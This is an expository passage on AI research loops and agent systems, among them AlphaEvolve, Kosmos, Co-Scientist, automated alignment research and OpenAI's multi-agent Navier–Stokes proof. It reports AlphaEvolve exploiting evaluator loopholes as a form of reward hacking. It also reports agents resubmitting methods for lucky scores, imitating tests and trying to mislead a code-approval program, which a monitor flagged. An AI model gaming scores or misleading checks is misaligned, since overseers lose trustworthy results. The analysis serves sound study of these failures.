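Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that helps assign jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine with free memory but no free processing power is of little use, so the rule should use up both at a similar rate. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

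−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and favours the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each gets −3. One on which it would take 80% of the free processing power and 20% of the free memory gets −5.25, so the scheduler prefers the first.

The evaluator was a simulator based on past workloads. Engineers tested the rule on more recent workloads before deploying it in all of Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule only ranks machines that have room for the job, so a bad version could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that could not run it.

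AlphaEvolve also made a piece of code used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. It made part of another widely used computation 32% faster, and human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. Its improvement to a chip design was less impressive, because other design software independently found the same simplification.

AlphaEvolve thus helped train later versions of the models it relies on. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and estimate that each cycle of improvement takes months. The cycle also depends on people, who chose what to optimize and put the results into use.

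### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano, with Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. It fell short on the other eight. The team also published its failures, including problems it had tried only briefly.

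Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have gotten any one of the results in a few months, but that the team, who often weren't experts in the field, needed only a day or two for each.

For most problems, the team used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for an object, as it had done with matrices. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that made big changes tended to do well early on, and those that made fine adjustments did well later.

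The team also asked for programs that work for every size of a problem. This led to a new construction of Kakeya sets in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. Gemini Deep Think then proved that the construction works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

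Expert advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on a related problem. At first it found only mediocre constructions. The team ran it again and told it how good a construction was possible, but not how to build one, and it soon found constructions of that quality. Olympiad problems offer a similar guarantee, because solvers know that a solution exists.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve also found an optimal arrangement of tiles for the 2025 olympiad problem that neither gold-level system had solved. A full solution also requires a proof that fewer tiles would not work, which an evaluator that counts tiles can't provide.

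In a separate project, mathematicians had AlphaEvolve look for pairs of permutations (orderings of a list) that scored high on a certain measure of complexity. They noticed that the resulting program became very short when the length of the list was a power of 2, which led them to an unexpected structure, a high-dimensional cube. The evaluator did not reward such cubes, so the discovery depended on someone reading the program.

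### When the evaluator has loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. For example, a user may want a function that is never negative, but a computer can check only a finite number of points, so a program can score highly with a function that dips below zero between those points.

In a blog post reposted as *math discovery at scale*, Tao describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good" at finding such exploits. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first evaluator accepted approximately equal distances, which allowed degenerate answers with several corners almost in the same place. Those corners are almost equally far from any other corner, but a mathematician would not call the shape a solution.

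The search can exploit a loophole in the evaluator even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. If one edit in a thousand does so by accident, the evaluator gives it a high score, and the scaffold shows it to the model as an example to improve. The effect is the same as reward hacking in training, although the model's weights do not change.

Besides having no loopholes, a good evaluator should reward partial progress. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the team got better results with a score based on the distances between the cylinders than with the more obvious count of touching pairs. The count is the same whether two cylinders almost touch or are far apart, so it doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a solution.

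### Smaller budgets, better notes and changing weights

Packing 26 circles into a square, under the same rules as the five-circle example, has become a standard test for later systems. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the best known sum of radii was 2.634 before AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that a system from Sakana AI reached 2.63598 after fewer than 150 program evaluations, where earlier systems typically needed thousands.

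ShinkaEvolve's evaluator allowed errors of up to 0.0000001 and AlphaEvolve's allowed none, but this difference can't explain the improvement. Shrinking all 26 circles by the permitted error would remove any overlap and reduce the sum of their radii by only 0.0000026, whereas ShinkaEvolve's lead was about 0.00012. The record is therefore real, but the gain is less than 0.005%, so it is better evidence of efficiency than of a new idea about packing.

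*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. With matched budgets, it beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine. The developers made these comparisons themselves, but the results suggest that the method does not depend on Google's models or computing resources.

Other successors change what the system stores or how it uses its budget. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a system that stores ideas as well as programs. *EvoAlloc* (2026) adds an agent that chooses which programs get a full evaluation. One of its circle-packing programs tries several starting layouts, makes up to 35,000 small adjustments to each, and returns the best result. Much of the search therefore happens when the program runs, after the model has written it.

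ThetaEvolve also trains the model during the search, a form of test-time reinforcement learning. Some of the progress is therefore stored in the weights, which people can't read as they can a program. If developers reward each edit only for its own score, the training favours immediate improvements. If they also rewarded an edit when later programs built on it did well, the training would favour edits that lead to improvements many calls later, which is closer to the long-term optimization Carlsmith worried about.

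### Where the optimization takes place

In AlphaEvolve, each call to the model is brief and produces only a suggested change. The database stores the progress, and the evaluator defines the goal. The prompt also describes the goal, but where the prompt and evaluator differ, the evaluator determines which programs survive. Programs that exploit a loophole in the evaluator can therefore dominate a search even when the prompt clearly states what the user wants.

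Critics of the separation claim can object that the whole loop is still an optimizer. It pursues a higher score through thousands of calls, recovers from failures and finds routes nobody expected, so it wants the score in Soares's behaviourist sense. The loopholes strengthen the objection, because he and Yudkowsky expect a powerful search to find such unrequested ways around obstacles.

Defenders can reply that the goal is explicit and the system's reach is limited to what the evaluator scores. Anyone can read the evaluator and change it, which nobody can do with a goal hidden in a model's weights. The whole loop is also a bounded run, because it stops when the budget runs out. The user decides whether to start another run and with what goal, which can be the hardest part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints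 and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The reply is convincing about who chooses the goal but less convincing about what the system can affect. The score determines which programs the loop rewards, but it doesn't restrict what those programs can do. Unlike one of AlphaProof's tactics, a Python program can delete files or contact other computers if the machine it runs on allows this. If a program could edit the file that contains its own score, that might be the easiest way to get a high one. What the system can affect therefore depends on how well engineers isolate the programs and how narrow the task is. Google's scheduling rule, for instance, can only return a number.

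AlphaEvolve is good evidence that a loop can keep working toward a goal for days without having chosen it, using a model that retains nothing between calls. It is weaker evidence that such a loop is enough for problem-solving in general. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic evaluator as the main limitation, and they exclude tasks that require experiments by hand. A simulator can score thousands of scheduling rules in a few days, while a single drug trial can take years.

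## AI scientist systems that run research cycles for hours

Since 2024, several developers have built "AI scientists" for open-ended research questions, such as why one kind of brain cell dies before another. Like AlphaEvolve, these systems store their progress outside the model. AlphaEvolve's database holds programs and their scores, which is enough when the goal is a faster program or a denser packing. Answers to open-ended questions have no such score, so AI scientists store hypotheses, results and summaries of papers instead.

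Most AI scientist systems share a basic design. One component searches for and reads papers, another writes and runs code to analyse data, and others propose hypotheses, rank them or write the report. Developers call each component an agent, although it may be only a language model with its own instructions and tools. Each agent receives one task and the relevant parts of a shared record. It adds its results to the record before its context window is cleared, and a coordinating program uses the updated record to assign the next tasks. Because the record persists between model calls, a project can grow far beyond what fits in one context window.

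### Kosmos and its world model

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI scientist system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos carries out up to ten reading and analysis tasks and adds summaries of the results to a structured, shared record that the developers call a "world model". It then queries this record to propose tasks for the next cycle.

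A run lasts up to 12 hours and produces three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it. In an average run, the system performs 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature searches, executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers.

In one run, scientists gave Kosmos data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months. They asked why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's damage begins, are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere. Kosmos first found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons. A literature search showed that the gene codes for a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fatty molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane.

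The next analysis showed that the gene became less active with age. Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that nine had declined too. Without flippases, a molecule that immune cells treat as an "eat me" signal can stay on the outside of the cell. Kosmos therefore checked the brain's immune cells and found that their genes for engulfing other cells had become more active.

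The researchers who collected the data had missed this pattern, and they later found a weaker version of it in another group's data. All the evidence concerns gene activity, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that immune cells remove the neurons. The run also illustrates the record's purpose, because each analysis built on results from agents whose context windows had already emptied.

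### How much of a Kosmos report is true

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check each one by doing their own analysis or literature search. The experts did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The counts below are whole numbers worked out from the paper's percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
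|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The sample included only 19 statements of interpretation, so the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. That type's figure is still the most worrying, because interpretation is usually the reason for doing the research. A typical finding in a Kosmos report rests on 25 claims. If a fifth of them are wrong, the reader has to identify five errors per finding.

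In a run on heart disease, Kosmos's analysis closely matched that of human analysts. Each identified 32 blood proteins that may affect scarring of the heart, and 31 were on both lists. Kosmos's interpretation was less well supported. It suggested that a particular genetic variant affects the leading protein by disrupting a binding site, but current databases predict no such site at that position.

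The developers also estimate that a run does the equivalent of 4.1 months of expert work. They allow 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, which gives 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis for an average run. The total of 707 hours is about four months at 174 hours a month. This estimate measures how much work Kosmos did, but an expert might have reached the same finding after reading 50 well-chosen papers. Collaborating scientists estimated that the findings would have taken them about six months. They are better placed to judge, but there were only seven estimates, and many of the collaborators are also co-authors.

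People did all the laboratory work that produced new data for Kosmos, and they sometimes shaped the conclusions. In a 35-cycle run on Alzheimer's disease, the researchers decided that the findings after cycle 8 made a more coherent story, so they wrote new titles and summaries for these and had Kosmos produce the final report from them. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value, and that no automatic method can reliably identify which of its claims matter.

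### Hypotheses in a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and research plans, and people do the experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Supervisor agent divides a scientist's goal among specialist agents. Some of them draft hypotheses, review them and group similar ones. A Ranking agent compares hypotheses in simulated debates, and an Evolution agent rewrites the winners. Another agent looks for recurring faults and advises the others for the next round. The Supervisor regularly saves the state of the work to a "context memory" and decides when to stop.

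The tournament gives hypotheses Elo ratings. In the usual chess formula for Elo, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 76% for a 200-point lead. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones.

But a language model picks the winner of each match. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns that debates, tournaments and reviewer agents all amount to one model grading another. Rising ratings could therefore mean that the hypotheses are improving, or only that they appeal more to the model.

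Human experts' rankings were less impressive. On 11 goals, the experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. Gottweis and colleagues say the test was too small for reliable conclusions.

Laboratory tests are better evidence. Cancer specialists reviewed 30 of the system's suggestions for repurposing existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and selected five. Three of these stopped leukaemia cells from growing in a dish. The researchers then asked the system for drugs that nobody had tested against the disease, and experts chose three from the list. One of them, KIRA6, halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the concentration needed for non-cancerous control cells. But two of the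 other three leukaemia types needed a higher concentration than the control cells did, so the drug would at best suit some patients.

In another test, microbiologists asked the system how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not published it. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. The microbiologists helped the system by choosing a question they knew had an answer, as the setters of olympiad problems do.

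### Robin and a drug for an eye disease

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed ten possible mechanisms and used a language model to rank ways of testing them. The top-ranked idea was to help cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear waste. Robin then suggested 30 existing drugs that might do this.

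Researchers tested five of the top candidates on cultured cells and uploaded the data. One drug worked, and Robin's next round of suggestions included a related one, ripasudil, already approved in Japan for glaucoma. Ripasudil had the strongest effect of the drugs tested. It increased the uptake of test particles 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis, but 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the same data. The human analyst also corrected for background signal, but this correction was small, and Ghareeb and colleagues do not explain the gap. The drug helped cultured cells in both analyses, but the size of the effect matters a lot when deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial.

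Robin's original contribution was to connect a known effect of a drug to a disease. Its literature search had found a single paper showing that the first successful drug helps such cells engulf material, and Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had proposed using this class of drug for that purpose in the dry form of the disease. Some of OpenAI's mathematical proofs similarly combined scattered ideas.

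An earlier version of Robin could choose which tool to use next, but it nearly always used the tools in the same order. Its developers therefore replaced that version with a fixed program that calls the models in that order, to make the system more stable. This supports Drexler's view that people can divide research into separate services, at least for a project that screens existing drugs.

### Sakana's papers and what peer review can show

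Sakana AI's system does machine learning research, where experiments can run on a computer without a laboratory. The first version relied on code templates that people had written. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a successor that works without them. It writes several versions of an experiment, keeps the best-performing code and builds new versions from it, while a manager agent moves the project from one stage to the next. People set the field of research, and the system chooses the exact question and forms its own hypotheses.

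Three papers written by Sakana's system went to a workshop at a 2025 machine learning conference, where the reviewers didn't know who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

Getting an AI-generated paper accepted is an interesting result but weak evidence of research ability. When a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the acceptances.

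### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues ran a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote the papers grade the results. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ too much from the data a certain kind of model was built to handle.

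Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, separate funds for computing, and full internet access. It could delegate work, keep a research log and ask other AI systems for reviews. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The literature reviews impressed the human graders, who also thought that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

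The agents gave up on good ideas too easily. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six ways of building a detector, using small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

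The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons that the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both spent less than half of the money they had for model calls. They also forgot instructions during the run, such as the nine-page limit, which both papers exceeded.

A repeat of the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had most of the same problems, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

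Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The study discloses that some of its lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. However, the papers' faults were serious enough that a preference for human work is unlikely to explain both rejections.

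### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that make small language models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Success in this kind of research is easy to measure.

For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests. For each test, it calculated

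closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect has closed a quarter of the gap. The program combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 0.33. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

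The agents reduced all ten behaviours. In each case, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. In two comparisons on flattery, however, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The conditions favoured the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. More surprisingly, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

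Some agents tried to cheat, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. This can work when scores are noisy, because the best of ten equally good runs is typically about one and a half standard deviations above their average. Other agents tried to imitate the tests in their training data or to mislead the program that approved their code. Chen and colleagues excluded all the flagged methods from their results.

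### What a score adds

The main agents in both studies used the same model, so the model's general ability can't explain the difference in results.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A publishable answer to an open question | Higher scores on several tests |
| Time | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
| Feedback during the run | Written reviews by AI systems | A number after each attempt |
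| Final judge | Authors of the original papers | An unseen test and a simulated audit |

This is not a controlled comparison, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the number of agents and the scaffold, but it suggests that agents can use a score more easily than written criticism. With a score, an agent can try a hundred methods, keep the best one and build on it without understanding why most of the others failed. When a review lists a fatal flaw alongside a dozen small complaints, the agent has to decide which one matters, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at this. Similarly, Kosmos was much more accurate when reporting analyses that someone can rerun than when interpreting them.

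The score also depends on a lot of human work. People had to decide what counts as deception, find several different tests for it and check that the tests worked. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues envisage people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining the best ones. This is close to Drexler's picture of research as a set of services, and it is good evidence for the sufficiency claim in areas where people can agree on a measure.

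The rejected papers do not show that open-ended research requires persistent agents. The agents in the shadow evaluations had memory, tools and freedom to act for six days and still failed, although Gwern's argument implies that these should help most on hard projects. A fair test would also need short runs on the same two questions, with the original authors deciding what to try after each run. Nobody has reported such a test.

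### Whether twelve hours in a record counts as persistence

Kosmos keeps the same objective across about 200 separate agent runs, and that objective guides the choice of tasks in every cycle. The objective lasts longer than any single run, like the goal in the loop that repeatedly tried to speed up a website.

Kosmos as a whole, however, works in bounded runs, with a great deal of planning inside each one. A scientist writes the objective, the run stops after 12 hours at most, and Kosmos then pursues nothing further. It has the second part of agency, holding a goal over time, but only until the run ends. It would have a persistent objective in the full sense if it used its final report to write the next objective and started again by itself.

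Very little in the design prevents longer runs. The 12-hour limit is a setting, and Chen and colleagues ran similar agents for a week on two larger models. Each attempt in their main experiments began in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, but the goal and past results were stored in files, a forum and a leaderboard. An objective can evidently carry over from session to session for as long as someone keeps paying for the computing.

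Kosmos also chooses more of its own goal than a theorem prover, which is given the exact statement to prove. The objective "Propose mechanisms of vulnerability" leaves Kosmos to decide which mechanism is worth pursuing, and in the mouse study that decision was most of the scientific question. Choosing the means becomes harder to separate from choosing the end as the objective gets broader.

An agent can keep a record of its work and still change its objective. A software fault forced the sessions in the shadow evaluations to restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and each time the agent resumed the project from its files. Yet the same agents lost track of explicit rules, and one replaced the goal of building a detector with the goal of showing that nobody could build one. People can notice such a change by reading the record, but they also need a way to act on it. Co-Scientist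 lets scientists refine the goal at any time, whereas Kosmos, as described in 2025, gives them no way to intervene between cycles.

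## Runs of many coordinated agents over days

In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Kosmos pursues one objective through about 200 agent runs in 12 hours. OpenAI's effort lasted for days and people intervened along the way, so it is harder to classify as a bounded run than Kosmos.

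### When a fluid's speed becomes infinite

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to liquids and gases. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force, such as stirring. The second term describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can strengthen small swirls, while viscosity smooths them out. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity.

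A simpler equation shows how this could happen. Suppose a single speed u obeys du/dt = u² + 1, where u² is the self-strengthening and 1 is a constant outside force. Starting from rest, u equals tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2 (about 1.57), even though the outside force stays at 1. If friction adds a −3u term, the equation becomes du/dt = u² − 3u + 1, and the speed levels off at about 0.38. In a real flow, self-strengthening and friction compete at every point in three dimensions.

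Clay's official problem description lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them would qualify for the prize. Statements A and B say that smooth flows stay smooth forever. Statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, say that smooth flows can break down, in infinite space for C and in a space that repeats in every direction for D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of both C and D.

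In OpenAI's solution, a force sets a still fluid moving, and a vortex spirals inward, getting thinner and faster. Its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite, because the fast region shrinks. For example, if a region halves in length, width and height while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit of volume quadruples, so its total energy halves.

Keeping the force smooth is the hard part. It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force it requires, but that force usually becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

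### From a rumour to a proof

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, so they launched the model on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message others in their group. Staff gave the groups different versions of each problem. For example, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows stay smooth, while others looked for a blowup.

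One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a blowup is possible without any outside force. The result surprised OpenAI's staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in the agents' prompts.

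A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean. The 88 hours appear to include the Euler run. If so, the agents could build on the Euler solution for at most about 38 hours.

### What people did during the run

OpenAI's staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance.

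Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

According to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so people seem to have selected ideas more than supplied them. But selection can matter a great deal when thousands of agents are following different leads, because one good decision can save most of them from wasted work. OpenAI could measure the value of this selection by running the same groups again without passing ideas between them. The Euler proof may be better evidence of what agents can do by themselves, because OpenAI mentions no exchange of ideas between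 groups before that proof.

### Three messages an hour

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes. For 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or about three messages an hour over 88 hours. If most of the work happened in the last 38 hours, the rate was closer to seven an hour. These averages are rough because the number of agents changed and some of the work may have come from other groups.

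Agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they did far more reasoning than talking. No agent can have read everything the others sent, because even at 100 tokens each, 2.7 million messages would total 270 million tokens, about 20 times what the average agent wrote. Someone or something had to choose which messages each agent saw, which may be why collecting the best ideas with Codex was useful.

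Multiplying the number of agents by the elapsed time gives a better idea of the scale than either number alone.

| Problem | Agents at once | Elapsed time | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover conjecture | Up to 64 | Just under 1 hour | Up to 64 |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | About 5,000 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 38 to 88 hours | 380,000 to 880,000 |

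The last row assumes that all 10,000 agents ran throughout. Its lower figure equals one agent working without a break for 43 years.

Across all the problems it tried, OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. More than half of the September tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI's announcement reports a solution to only one of those, the Euler problem. The internal model's running costs are unknown, but OpenAI told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The ten results that OpenAI announced in August had used about $200 of tokens each.

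### The dispute over priority and data

The rumours that started OpenAI's effort related to work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports, from Buckmaster's statement, that the two had worked together privately for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August they obtained a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, and a week later they verified it in Lean.

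Tao (2026) called this "a remarkable achievement". Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method, which adds a small, rapidly varying ripple to an existing flow. The flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates, and the process repeats at a smaller scale.

Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain that the rumours probably concerned this private project. The mathematician asked for details and offered computing time. Three days later, Buckmaster learned in calls with the same mathematician and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the company had proved a blowup for Navier–Stokes with an outside force. He found this suspicious because he knew of nobody else using that approach.

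Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that Buckmaster also says Bubeck offered to let him write the paper on the full result if it credited OpenAI's model and did not list Alpöge as an author. Buckmaster refused. On 7 September, he released three rough drafts, about 245 pages in all, with a statement criticising OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

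OpenAI gives a different account of its approach to the pair. The company says it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. It says it learned only then that their result was about the Euler equations. It recognises their priority on the version with an outside force, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public.

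The dispute over data concerns the drafts that the pair kept in Codex. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* points out that OpenAI trains its models on content from individual accounts unless users opt out. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that, after an internal review, the company said Buckmaster's prompts could not have affected the system, even through training.

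The public evidence does not show that OpenAI used the drafts. Its agents proved a stronger result about the Euler equations, with no outside force, and OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. The agents could also have used a force for Navier–Stokes without a leak, because Clay's problem statement allows one and OpenAI had assigned the versions with a force to some of the groups. But Buckmaster's question is reasonable given the default settings, and outsiders can't check an internal investigation.

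The pair's work may have mattered even if OpenAI's agents did not need the drafts. A rumour that someone has solved a problem makes it look less hopeless, much as olympiad contestants benefit from knowing that a solution exists. The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes, but it led OpenAI to try. Understanding AI argues that spending millions of dollars to overtake an academic breaks the norms of mathematics, because researchers would have to hide promising early results if everyone did it.

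### What mathematicians have accepted so far

Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians before Clay will consider it. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

The paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team found that the Lean proof does not match the paper, still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

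Most mathematicians who study these equations are more interested in a fluid with no outside force. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a blowup for that version too, again with extensive help from AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. He finds the strategy broadly clear but says the paper still needs to be written up properly. The pair posted a Lean formalization but had not released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so outsiders could not yet fully check the result.

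They and Matei Coiculescu also released a readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force, the problem OpenAI's 100 agents had worked on.

### Whether this was still a bounded run

At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's model had an average of 90 minutes for each problem. Fourteen months later, the Navier–Stokes effort took 88 hours. AlphaProof had already worked for three days on olympiad problems in 2024, so the larger change was that thousands of general-purpose agents could share their progress and keep working on a research problem for days.

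A run of this kind relies much less on any single context window. The average agent wrote about 200 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-R1-Zero could in its longest responses, and any agent could pass an idea to others in its group. OpenAI's staff can't have assigned every task to 10,000 agents by hand, so the agents or their scaffold must have divided much of the work. Agents that can communicate can also coordinate on actions outside their task.

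Partway through the project, OpenAI replaced the model behind the agents with a version that had received more training, and work continued toward the same objective. The new model could pick up the project because its goal and progress were in the prompts, messages and results. This is good evidence that a long effort does not need a model with a lasting aim of its own.

In another respect, the effort fits the definition of a bounded run only loosely. Unlike Epoch AI with its Erdős problems, OpenAI did not announce a limit on time or computation in advance. People added agents when the Euler result looked promising, and might have added more if those had failed. The effort was probably closer to a series of bounded runs, with people deciding after each stage what the agents should do next and how much computing they would get.

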